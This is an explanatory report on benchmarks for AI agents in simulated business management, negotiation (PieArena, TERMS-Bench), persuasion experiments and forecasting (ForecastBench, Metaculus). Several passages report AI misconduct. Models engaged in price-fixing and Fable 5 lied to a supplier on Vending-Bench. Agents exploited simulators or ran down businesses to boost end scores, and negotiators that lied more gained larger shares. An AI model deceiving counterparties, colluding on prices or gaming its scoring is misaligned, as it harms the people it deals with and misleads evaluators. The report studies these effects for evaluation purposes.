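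Models often wrote down the right rule but didn't follow it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked out a correct formula for whether a task could meet its deadline and resolved to do one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four tasks without inspecting any, and over the run it averaged seven at once. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month of cash left but didn't change course. Even Opus 4.6 once accepted work from a client on its own blacklist. He and colleagues conclude that coherence depends on a chain of steps (noticing, recording, retrieving and acting) and that different models fail at different steps.

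The benchmark's instructions may partly explain Sonnet's overload. They recommend that every agent run several tasks at once when possible, although they also explain that employees then divide their time. An agent that takes the recommendation too far will look like a poor planner.

### Planning with a checkable answer

Low scores in these simulations could mean that models plan badly or that final cash is a poor measure of planning. A test with verifiable answers helps separate the two explanations. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. A travel plan has to fit train times, opening hours, hotel preferences and a budget into a minute-by-minute schedule. A shopping task requires the right set of products, and sometimes coupons combine so that choosing a more expensive item lowers the total. Each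 task is designed to have one best solution, and code checks the result.

The best model, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, got 44.6% of tasks completely right, averaged over travel and shopping. The tasks have no rivals, and luck doesn't affect a plan's outcome. The figure doesn't describe current models, but it shows that those from 2025 had trouble with planning even when grading was reliable. In 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5, the most common faults were in fitting the parts of a plan together, such as overlapping times or a combination of items that wasn't the cheapest.

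The grading rule still matters a great deal. On travel tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 85.8% when plans earned partial credit and 35.0% when they had to meet every requirement. Scattered errors alone would be expected to produce a drop about this large. GPT-5.2 passed an average of 88.5% of eight groups of common-sense checks and met all the user's personal requirements 83.3% of the time. If those results were independent, it would pass everything in about 0.885⁸ × 0.833 = 31% of cases, slightly less often than it did. Zhang and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that agents struggle to combine correct parts into a coherent whole, but that additional weakness isn't needed to explain the low rate of perfect plans.

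Small mistakes matter less in a business simulation scored on final cash than in a checkable plan, because a company can recover from a bad week, while a plan has to be entirely right. The two tests could therefore rank two models differently even if both were free of noise.

### What final cash measures

Scores on these benchmarks partly reflect bookkeeping. YC-Bench shows agents exactly how much work a task needs and how fast each employee works, yet many agents missed deadlines because they assigned too few people or the wrong ones. These mistakes reflect poor arithmetic or attention more than poor strategy. CEO-Bench also rewards database and programming skills, which are largely checkable. Chen and colleagues tried to isolate planning by counting how often agents used the word "if" in their notes. Stronger models used it more, but the count is a crude measure of planning. A model can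 write down contingencies and then fail to follow them, as Sonnet did with its rule about one task at a time.

Results also depend on the software around the model, so a ranking under one setup may not hold under another. In CEO-Bench, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Claude Code and Codex, their developers' own coding tools, than in the researchers' minimal setup. They also took far fewer turns per simulated day in the coding tools. In YC-Bench, letting agents see 30 past turns instead of 20 raised GPT-5.4 Mini's average funds by 123% but made GPT-5.4 much less productive.

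An agent can also score well in ways that a real owner wouldn't want. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run had no customers left by day 420, and Opus 4.8's lost all of its customers midway through. Both still finished with a profit, because the score counts cash and not the value of a company that could continue after day 500. Running down the business can therefore be excellent planning for a simulation with a known end date.

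A model may also raise its score by exploiting the simulator. In Vending-Bench, a language model plays the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues warn that such a supplier may reward promises no real one would believe. To avoid this, they used explicit rules for nearly everything in CEO-Bench. The score can also depend on how badly a model is willing to behave to make money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors, with less price-fixing, but earned less. Honesty may have reduced its earnings, though a social media post reproduced on Backlist gives another reason from the model's documentation, which is that hostile agents could exploit Opus 4.8 more easily. Bad behaviour doesn't guarantee a high score either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a rival's lower price, yet according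 to Chen and colleagues its average balance was only about $5,700.

If all three simulations measure the same planning ability well, they should mostly agree on which models are better. The few comparisons available are mixed. Gemini 3 Flash did much better than Sonnet 4.6 in YC-Bench but went bankrupt in all three CEO-Bench runs, while Sonnet went bankrupt in one. He and colleagues note that Sonnet also ranks above Gemini 3 Flash on Vending-Bench. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.7 in CEO-Bench but lost to it in Vending-Bench 2. The simulations may require different skills, or there may have been too few runs to rank the models correctly.

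### How many runs a comparison needs

A rough calculation shows how little three runs can settle. Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million in YC-Bench, with $750,000 on one seed, so its other two runs must have averaged $1.53 million. That implies a standard deviation, σ, of at least $0.45 million. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two equally variable models, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about this many runs of each:

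n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/d)²

| True difference in average funds | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|
| $876,000 (the measured gap between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) | about 5 |
| $300,000 | about 35 |
| $60,000 (the measured gap between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5) | about 880 |

YC-Bench can separate the best models from the middling ones with a few more runs, but its ranking of the top two is almost meaningless. The estimates of how many runs are needed are rough, because three runs give a poor estimate of σ, and doubling σ would quadruple the runs needed. Comparing models seed by seed would halve the number of runs if half the variation came from some seeds being easier for both models.

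CEO-Bench ran each model three times on the same seed, so the spread between runs shows how inconsistent a model is in one simulated world, but not how it would do in others. YC-Bench ran each model only once on each seed, so differences between its runs could come from the model's inconsistency or from differences between worlds. Several runs on each of several seeds would separate the two.

Ranking models by their best run, as Chen and colleagues do, makes unreliable models look better. A model that succeeds in one run out of three has a 70% chance of at least one success in three attempts. For a model that succeeds twice as often, the chance is 96%, so both will usually succeed at least once. Fable 5 went bankrupt in one of its three runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in two. If those were their true rates, it would take about 32 runs of each model to show the difference reliably. If each run cost as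 much as the model's best run ($265 and $153), the total would be about $13,000.

### Length and strategic difficulty

A long task can be hard because it offers more chances to fail. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake each week. Over the 71 weeks of CEO-Bench, it would avoid bankruptcy only about half the time, even if every week's decisions were easy. Time horizons, which measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human, don't distinguish a task like this from one that depends on a single difficult choice.

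Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench illustrate the difference. Once Fable 5 found workable products and suppliers in Vending-Bench 2, its money grew fairly steadily as it kept restocking. In CEO-Bench, it had to lose more than a third of its cash before its investment paid off. Both simulations last a year or more, but only CEO-Bench requires the agent to persist with a plan that appears, from its cash balance, to be failing.

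An evaluator can measure the effects of length and a changing market separately by varying one and holding the other constant. Chen and colleagues kept the length at 500 days and removed the competitor, which made the task much easier for Sonnet 4.6. This is good evidence that the changing market, and not length alone, causes much of the difficulty. They also cut the simulation to 50 days, and no model they tested finished above its starting cash. They take this to mean that models are weak even at short-term goals, but investments may not pay back within 50 days. Without a scripted or human result for the short version, it isn't clear that a profit was possible.

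*DeepPlanning* has a similar problem with its travel tasks. Scores fell as trips grew from two days to seven, but longer trips also have more constraints that affect one another. The shopping tasks are more informative about difficulty because the researchers made them harder by adding price limits and coupon rules. Accuracy fell on those tasks too.

### Simulated and real businesses

Evidence from real shops is sparse. In Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic had an AI agent run a small shop. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the first phase lost money because of accumulated mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit. The second phase went better, but it combined a newer model with new instructions, more tools and extra roles, so nobody can tell which of these changes helped.

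Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines run by AI agents, with sales of more than $14,000. Sales don't measure profit, because a shop can sell a lot by pricing below cost. Futurism describes an agent that took over a kiosk in a newspaper's offices with $1,000 and ruined it by ordering a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish. The article contrasts this with the strong simulated results of Opus 4.6, a model released more than half a year later. The contrast can't show whether the simulator is too easy, because the model and the setting both changed.

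These cases do suggest that the simulators leave out persuasion. Real customers can talk an agent into bad deals, whereas individual customers in CEO-Bench follow fixed rules about price and quality. A direct test of the simulators would give several models the same real shop, tools and starting money, then compare their profits with their simulator scores. There seems to be no published test of this kind. It would be slow, since each run takes months, and real profits are probably at least as noisy as simulated ones. Until someone does it, a high simulator score is evidence of skill at running simulated businesses, but how well it predicts real performance is unknown.

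## Measuring negotiation and persuasion

Negotiation tests measure how well a model does when the other party has its own goals and can argue back, and persuasion tests measure how much a model can change what people think or do.

### Scoring a bargain

A negotiator's reservation value is the worst price they would accept. It depends on what they can get if the talks fail, called their BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Their surplus is their gain over that alternative, and the two sides' surpluses add up to the pie. Negotiators create value by finding terms that make the pie larger, and claim value by taking a larger share of it.

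Suppose a job candidate has another offer worth $100,000 a year, and an employer would pay her up to $120,000 to work in its office. If they negotiate only salary, the pie is $20,000 whatever salary they agree on. Suppose they can also negotiate working from home, which is worth $20,000 a year to her and costs the employer $5,000. She would work from home for anything above $80,000, and the employer would pay up to $115,000, so the pie grows to $35,000.

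| Deal | Candidate's surplus | Employer's surplus | Pie | Candidate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office, $110,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 50% |
| Office, $115,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | 75% |
| Home, $97,000 | $17,000 | $18,000 | $35,000 | 49% |
| Home, $85,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 | 14% |

The candidate gets her largest share of the total value at $115,000 in the office, but she gains more by working from home for $97,000. An evaluator who measured only her share would rank the office deal higher, and measuring only the total value would miss how little she gets at $85,000.

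### PieArena

Zhu and colleagues adapted PieArena's six scenarios from MBA negotiation courses. Two are job offers with several issues to settle, two are about a single price, and one is a licence for an invention whose regulatory approval is uncertain. The sixth is a land sale where the buyer's and seller's requirements are incompatible, so the right result is no deal. The negotiators exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds.

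The land sale served as a screening test. Of 232 models that ran reliably, only 149 walked away in all six attempts. After further checks and the addition of some newly released models, the final set had 13 models, the newest from December 2025.

In mirror-play, two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer, which tests how much value they create. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 reached 94–96% of the maximum value, significantly more than the business students' 87%. Six models did significantly worse than the students. The researchers then added prompts that make a model keep private notes and plan each message. With this scaffolding, five models beat the students and none did significantly worse.

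These averages include only completed deals, which makes scaffolding look better than it was. With scaffolding, Grok 3's average rose from 85% to 96%, but the number of deals it closed fell from 19 out of 20 to 15. If failed talks are counted as zero, its average fell from 81% to 72%. Some of the failures may have been reporting errors, because a deal counted only if both sides reported identical terms.

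Cross-play pairs different models and ranks them by their share of the pie. The ranking formula extends the Bradley–Terry model from wins to shares. When model i plays role 1 against model j in scenario s, its expected share is

logistic(θ_i − θ_j + γx + φ_s), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is a model's skill, and φ_s is the advantage of role 1 in scenario s. x is +1 if model i speaks first and −1 if it speaks second, and γ is the effect of speaking first. Actual shares vary around the expected share by an amount estimated separately for each scenario.

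When a homeowner and a contractor haggled over a price, playing the better role helped nearly as much as being the best of the 13 models instead of the worst. φ was 0.47, so two equally skilled models would split the pie about 62 to 38. The gap in skill between the best and worst models was 0.58, which is worth a split of 64 to 36. Each pair of models swapped roles, so most of the role advantage would cancel out in a simple average, but correcting for role and speaking order still reduced the squared error in predicting new results by 16%.

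Without scaffolding, GPT-5 came first and Grok 4.1 Fast second. The ranking didn't distinguish six of the other models from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reference model. A single negotiation rating also hides how much a model's position varies between scenarios and types of play. Claude Opus 4.5 was first in the job negotiation but eleventh in the contractor negotiation, while GPT-5 was first in the contractor negotiation and eighth in the licence negotiation. Gemini 2.5 Flash created the least value of any model in mirror-play but came fourth in cross-play, where only a model's share of the value counts.

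Students also negotiated against GPT-5, which took 60% of the pie on average in 68 completed sales of a small property. However, the students were always the sellers, and there were no sessions between two people or two models to measure the effect of playing the buyer. In the contractor scenario, one role had an advantage large enough to produce a similar split. After a lesson on this kind of bargaining, the students negotiated over a job offer 40 times against GPT-5 with scaffolding, playing each role equally often. They took 54% of the pie, which was not significantly different from an even split.

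### What the behavioural profile adds

PieArena also records whether a model correctly calculates its own payoff from the final deal. GPT-5.2 always did, while GPT-4.1 did so only 5% of the time. Across 3,270 multi-issue deals, calculating more accurately than the other side had no detectable link with taking a larger share. Arithmetic may still help, because the analysis controlled for which models were playing, and this removed most of the variation in accuracy.

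Other measures detect faults that matter in deployment but have little to do with bargaining. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the required output format only 68% of the time. It often failed because it added explanations to its final answer.

An LLM judge also rated each negotiator's suitability for repeat business, based on integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct. Its ratings correlated at 0.73 with the average of two human annotators, whose own ratings correlated at 0.76 with each other. Negotiators rated better than their counterparts tended to take less of the pie, and those who lied more tended to take more, by about 2 percentage points per standard deviation in each case. The link between ratings and share is partly built in, because the judge's instructions deduct marks for ultimatums and one-sided demands, which are also ways of claiming value. Still,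 people may not want to deal again with a model that ranks high on payoffs. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) similarly found that profit alone missed things people value in a bargain.

### Why a rating can stay flat while models improve

Like other Bradley–Terry ratings, PieArena's would stay the same if all 13 models improved by the same amount. Chess ratings, as Arpad Elo described them, have the same limit. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) quotes him describing a rating as an estimate of a player's strength "computed from his performance in competition with other players".

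Using a fixed opponent solves the problem. Suppose this year's two best models split the pie evenly with each other, and each takes 55% against an unchanging bargaining program. Next year's best two also split it evenly, but each takes 70% against the program. Cross-play would show no progress, while the results against the program would show a gain of about 0.65 on PieArena's skill scale. PieArena's own reference point is less stable, because it sets Gemini 2.5 Flash's skill to zero and the researchers used an undated version of that model, which Google may update.

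*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more stable reference. It had 13 models haggle over a price in the same 1,800 episodes against a simulated buyer or seller. The simulated party has a hidden reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance, and follows fixed rules that include some randomness. Three scripts that concede at set rates provide a simple comparison. The best models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much surplus they obtained, so counting only deals would have missed the difference.

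Because the evaluator knows the simulator's rules, it can also calculate the best possible strategy and see where a model falls short. The model plays the same episodes under three conditions. In the first, it must work out the hidden facts itself. In the second, it receives the exact probabilities that the evidence supports, and in the third, it receives the facts themselves. Suppose it earns 50, 58 and 65 points respectively, and the best strategy earns 80. The model then loses 8 points to poor inference, 7 to unavoidable uncertainty, and 15 to poor use of known facts.

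A calculated benchmark can also show how much value is lost to delay. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, the models captured 91% of the available surplus, compared with 100% for the benchmark. But they took an average of 2.75 rounds, compared with the benchmark's 1.25. After subtracting the losses from delay, the models kept 65% of the surplus and the benchmark kept 96%.

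Fixed opponents weaken a test because a strategy can exploit their habits. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple strategy called MiCRO that beat the strongest entrants from four annual negotiation competitions without modeling its opponents. It won by exploiting regularities in the test scenarios. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some opponents secret or using several kinds. *Cattle Trade* (2026), a game of bidding and bluffing, varies the opponents, with 60 tournaments between models and 168 games in which one model plays three fixed programs.

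People can also serve as reference points. The students' 54% share against GPT-5 puts them about 0.15 above it on PieArena's scale for that scenario, and about 0.95 above Gemini 2.5 Flash. Uncertainty in the students' share alone means their lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.3, a range wider than the gap between many models. Evaluators would need far more human sessions to track yearly progress this way.

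### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

If A takes 60% of the pie against B, and B takes 60% against C, the cross-play formula predicts that A will take 69% against C. If C takes 60% against A instead, the results form a cycle that no set of ratings can fit.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives an exact test for win probabilities, which also works for shares under PieArena's formula. The test adds up the log-odds of each share p, ln(p/(1 − p)), around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. One rating per player can reproduce the results only if every loop adds up to zero. Here each 60% contributes 0.41, so the total is 1.22.

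When players beat each other in a cycle, the choice of opponents can determine which one looks best. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. A averages 50% if it plays B and C equally often. If the pool contains three copies of B and one of C, A averages 55%. C averages 45% against three copies of B and one of A. A developer could therefore raise a model's rating by adding opponents that it beats. Publishing the result for every pairing would expose this. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* also proposes giving each player several numbers instead of one, so that the ratings can represent cycles.

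Zhu and colleagues report no test for cycles, so it isn't clear how much cycles affect PieArena's ranking. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes earlier work on a wide range of games, which found that cycles were most common among players of medium skill and rarest among the best. If negotiation is similar, ratings of the best models may be more trustworthy than ratings of models with medium skill.

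### Persuasion scored by its effects

Persuasion is easier to measure on a fixed scale, because researchers can compare people who had a persuasive conversation with people who didn't. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

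| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. As coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their earlier conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

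The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The unrestricted result is the better guide to what AI can do in a text chat, but it doesn't show that the AI chooses better arguments than an expert. The rules may also have slowed people down by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply.

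The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from these figures, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 15 pence is more certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 11 to 18 pence.

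Most of the effect on attitudes was temporary. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the AI's effect among people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave.

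### Short exchanges and long relationships

A six-round negotiation between strangers leaves out much of what makes bargaining over months difficult. Over months, either side can remember a broken promise, warn others or find a new partner. PieArena's reputation rating can't capture these effects, because it is a judge's opinion of one transcript and doesn't influence later deals.

Suppose two firms make repeated deals, each with $100 to split, and there is a 5% chance after each deal that the relationship ends. They will make 20 deals on average, so a negotiator who takes half each time earns an average of $1,000. Harder tactics that take 52% earn more only if the chance of losing the partner stays below 5.2%. An increase of 0.2 percentage points therefore cancels a two-point gain in share, which is about the size of the gains PieArena associates with lying more or having a worse reputation.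 A ranking based on single deals could reverse in a long relationship.

Richer tests already give different results from tests of isolated bargains. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues simulated a freight market in which agents had to agree on prices and also be the other side's preferred partner. One agent, trained only on isolated negotiations, found a partner 62% of the time in a balanced market but only 16% when customers were scarce. None of the nine kinds of negotiating program they compared was best in every condition.

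*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a conquest game where players make private, non-binding deals and can break alliances. People were less reliable partners than the models and bargained harder, accepting 56% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 68% for the models. Prompts based on these differences raised the models' win rate from 22% to 33%, so part of their weakness came from their original instructions. Although players can betray each other, the consequences last only until the game ends.

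A closer test of long-term bargaining would have the same parties make many deals, remember earlier ones and choose whether to continue. It would also use human partners, because a simulated partner forgives or leaves only as its designer expects. Hackenburg and colleagues note a similar limit in their study, where all the persuaders were strangers to their audience. The AI's advantage may not hold against someone the audience already knows and trusts.

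## Measuring forecasting

Forecasting takes judgment, but forecasts can be scored objectively once the outcome is known. The score on a single forecast is mostly luck, so measuring forecasters well requires asking enough questions. It also requires choosing good questions and comparing people and models on equal terms.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

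If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when q equals p. Forecasters therefore do best by stating what they believe. The second term is unavoidable, so even a perfect forecaster averages 0.16 on events with a true probability of 80%.

A good forecaster needs both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, half of which happen:

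| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% for everything | 0.25 |
| B | 80% for 50 events, of which 40 happen, and 20% for the rest, of which 10 happen | 0.16 |
| C | 95% and 5% for the same two groups | 0.18 |

A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the events apart. C tells them apart as well as B does but is overconfident. Current models may already be well calibrated. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the forecasting startup Cassi doesn't correct its system's final probabilities because it finds LLMs broadly well calibrated.

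Raw Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. A mediocre forecaster can score 0.02 on events that almost never happen, while an excellent one scores 0.20 on close elections. To adjust for difficulty, evaluators can subtract the score of a reference forecast, such as a market price, on the same questions. Where there is no market, they can estimate difficulty from how other forecasters scored.

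### How ForecastBench works

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 1,000 regularly updated questions about future events, so no model could have seen the answers. It compared models with members of the public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy, on a random 200 questions. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

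Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's code and data, describes how a round works:

1. The organisers collect 250 market questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. They also generate 250 dataset questions from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict.
2. Ten days before forecasts are due, they freeze the set and record each market question's current price, which is the crowd's probability. Forecasters see this price.
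3. Each forecaster gives one probability for a market question and up to eight for a dataset question.
4. The scoring program compares the forecasts with the outcomes as they become known. A missing forecast counts as 50%.

Models appear on the main leaderboard 50 days after their first forecasts. Teams may use search, extra training or several models at once.

For market questions, the main leaderboard measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Subtracting this from the forecaster's Brier score gives an adjusted score, a, which is negative if the forecaster beats the market. The published Brier Index is

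100 × (1 − √(a + C)),

where C is the average difficulty of all market questions so far. On this scale, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, and the market averaged 0.1003, so a = −0.0173. With C at 0.0769 in August 2026, their index was 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6.

The index does not measure trends well because C changes as the organisers add questions. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024 and their adjusted score did not change. Evaluators who want to track progress should use the adjusted score.

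### Models against superforecasters

The superforecasters clearly beat the best model in the original comparison, and they were still ahead in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model (lower is better). Models had already overtaken the public, whose median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in about a year.

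By January 2026, the gap between the best models and the superforecasters was 0.017, which Bastani and colleagues equated with about one year of progress. They extrapolated that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One-sided tests of equal accuracy gave p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Another 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard covering only dataset questions.

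A test that finds no difference is weak evidence of equality when the uncertainty is large. Dominus gives these results for market questions, where lower is better and zero matches the market:

| Forecaster | Adjusted score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |

Cassi and the superforecasters answered different questions, so their errors should be roughly independent. On that assumption, the 95% interval for Cassi's lead of 0.005 is about −0.020 to 0.029. If scores on market questions also improve by 0.017 a year, Cassi could be more than a year behind or ahead of the superforecasters.

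Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, disputes the comparison in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). It objects that the human scores come from one session in 2024, when participants had many questions and little time, and that AI developers now know what kinds of dataset questions to expect. Superforecasters quoted in the company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* add that many questions reward access to data more than judgment, and that with so many systems entered, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Most of these objections are sound, though the company has a commercial interest in them. The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

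### Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids relying on old human scores by giving people and AI systems the same questions at about the same time. In the spring 2026 tournament of its FutureEval series, ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of ten AI bots answered 99 shared questions. The organisers chose the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection. The Pros had three days per question and could discuss it. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes, without seeing the Pros' answers.

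The head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), where each probability is the one the team gave to what actually happened. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The table combines results from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
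|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value of 0.935) |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did. In spring 2026 they gave it about 99% as much. The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and 2026, but the first four tournaments show no steady trend. Individual Pros did better than the team scores suggest, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including all of the top four.

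Metaculus also runs many models with one standard prompt, which makes them easier to compare. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points, the newer GPT-5.2 averaged 8.6 and the much older o3 averaged 8.5, with overlapping confidence intervals. A newer model isn't always a better forecaster, at least with this prompt. Raising a model's reasoning setting above its standard level improved its score in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested.

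The best-known result comes from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. In summer 2025, a bot from the startup Mantic finished eighth out of 549, the first AI in the top ten. Another startup, Preseen, came third in spring 2026, behind two people. In September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, a bot won for the first time. Bots also finished second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

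The Cup results are weaker evidence than the matches against the Pros. The Cup has only about fifty questions, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes, and its entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Points also depend on how long a forecast stays close to the truth, so a bot that checks the news constantly has an advantage over a person who updates once a week. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

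### With and without the crowd's forecast

On market questions, a model can do well by repeating the price in its prompt. ForecastBench measures the effect by running its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Dominus analysed 2,916 such pairs from 30 runs:

| Forecast | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
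| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price shown to forecasters, copied unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the price, these models did little better than answering 50% every time. When given the price, they still did worse than if they had copied it. They lack the tools that competing teams use, so the result is weak evidence of how the best systems would do without a crowd forecast. Nobody has run the same paired test on those systems, though there is a partial comparison for Cassi, which checks its forecast against the market and reconsiders when the two differ widely. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved an earlier version's score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the gap to the superforecasters at the time.

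Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market price on the due date. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than that price and none was significantly better. Before the correction, only two entries, Cassi and the superforecasters, clearly beat it. The due-date price had an average Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the price the forecasters saw ten days earlier, so the test was harder than Dominus suggests when it describes the entries as losing to the price the forecasters "were handed".

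Some entries' forecasts stay very close to the market price. One anonymous system's forecasts were within half a percentage point of it 67% of the time. This doesn't prove copying, because two good forecasts of the same event should often agree. The superforecasters also saw the price and sometimes used it. Using the market makes sense for a client who just wants the best probability, but improvement over the market is a better measure of the model's own skill than the total score, so it is more useful to an evaluator.

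### Leaks, easy questions and luck

Many developers test their systems on past questions because they get results immediately. These back-tests can leak the answers, since the training data may cover the event or a search may return an article that was updated afterward. Even a small leak can have a large effect. Suppose a system averages 0.16 on questions without leaks, but one question in ten leaks its answer and the system scores a perfect zero on those. Its overall average falls to 0.144. That improvement of 0.016 is about as large as the yearly progress that Bastani and colleagues measured on ForecastBench. Questions about the future avoid this problem, but developers have to wait for the results.

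Easy questions hide differences in skill. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. If one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance, another gives it 4%, and it doesn't happen, their scores differ by only 0.001. Other questions may be hard but unimportant. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that ForecastBench asks about the ratings of chess players and that Metaculus has asked its bots about podcast rankings.

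Correlated questions provide less information about a forecaster's skill than the same number of independent ones. A war in an oil-producing region might decide questions about petrol prices, inflation and shipping, and a forecaster who guessed right about the war would seem skilled on all of them. If the average correlation between n questions is ρ, they carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Fifty questions with an average correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to only about eight independent ones. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight for this reason.

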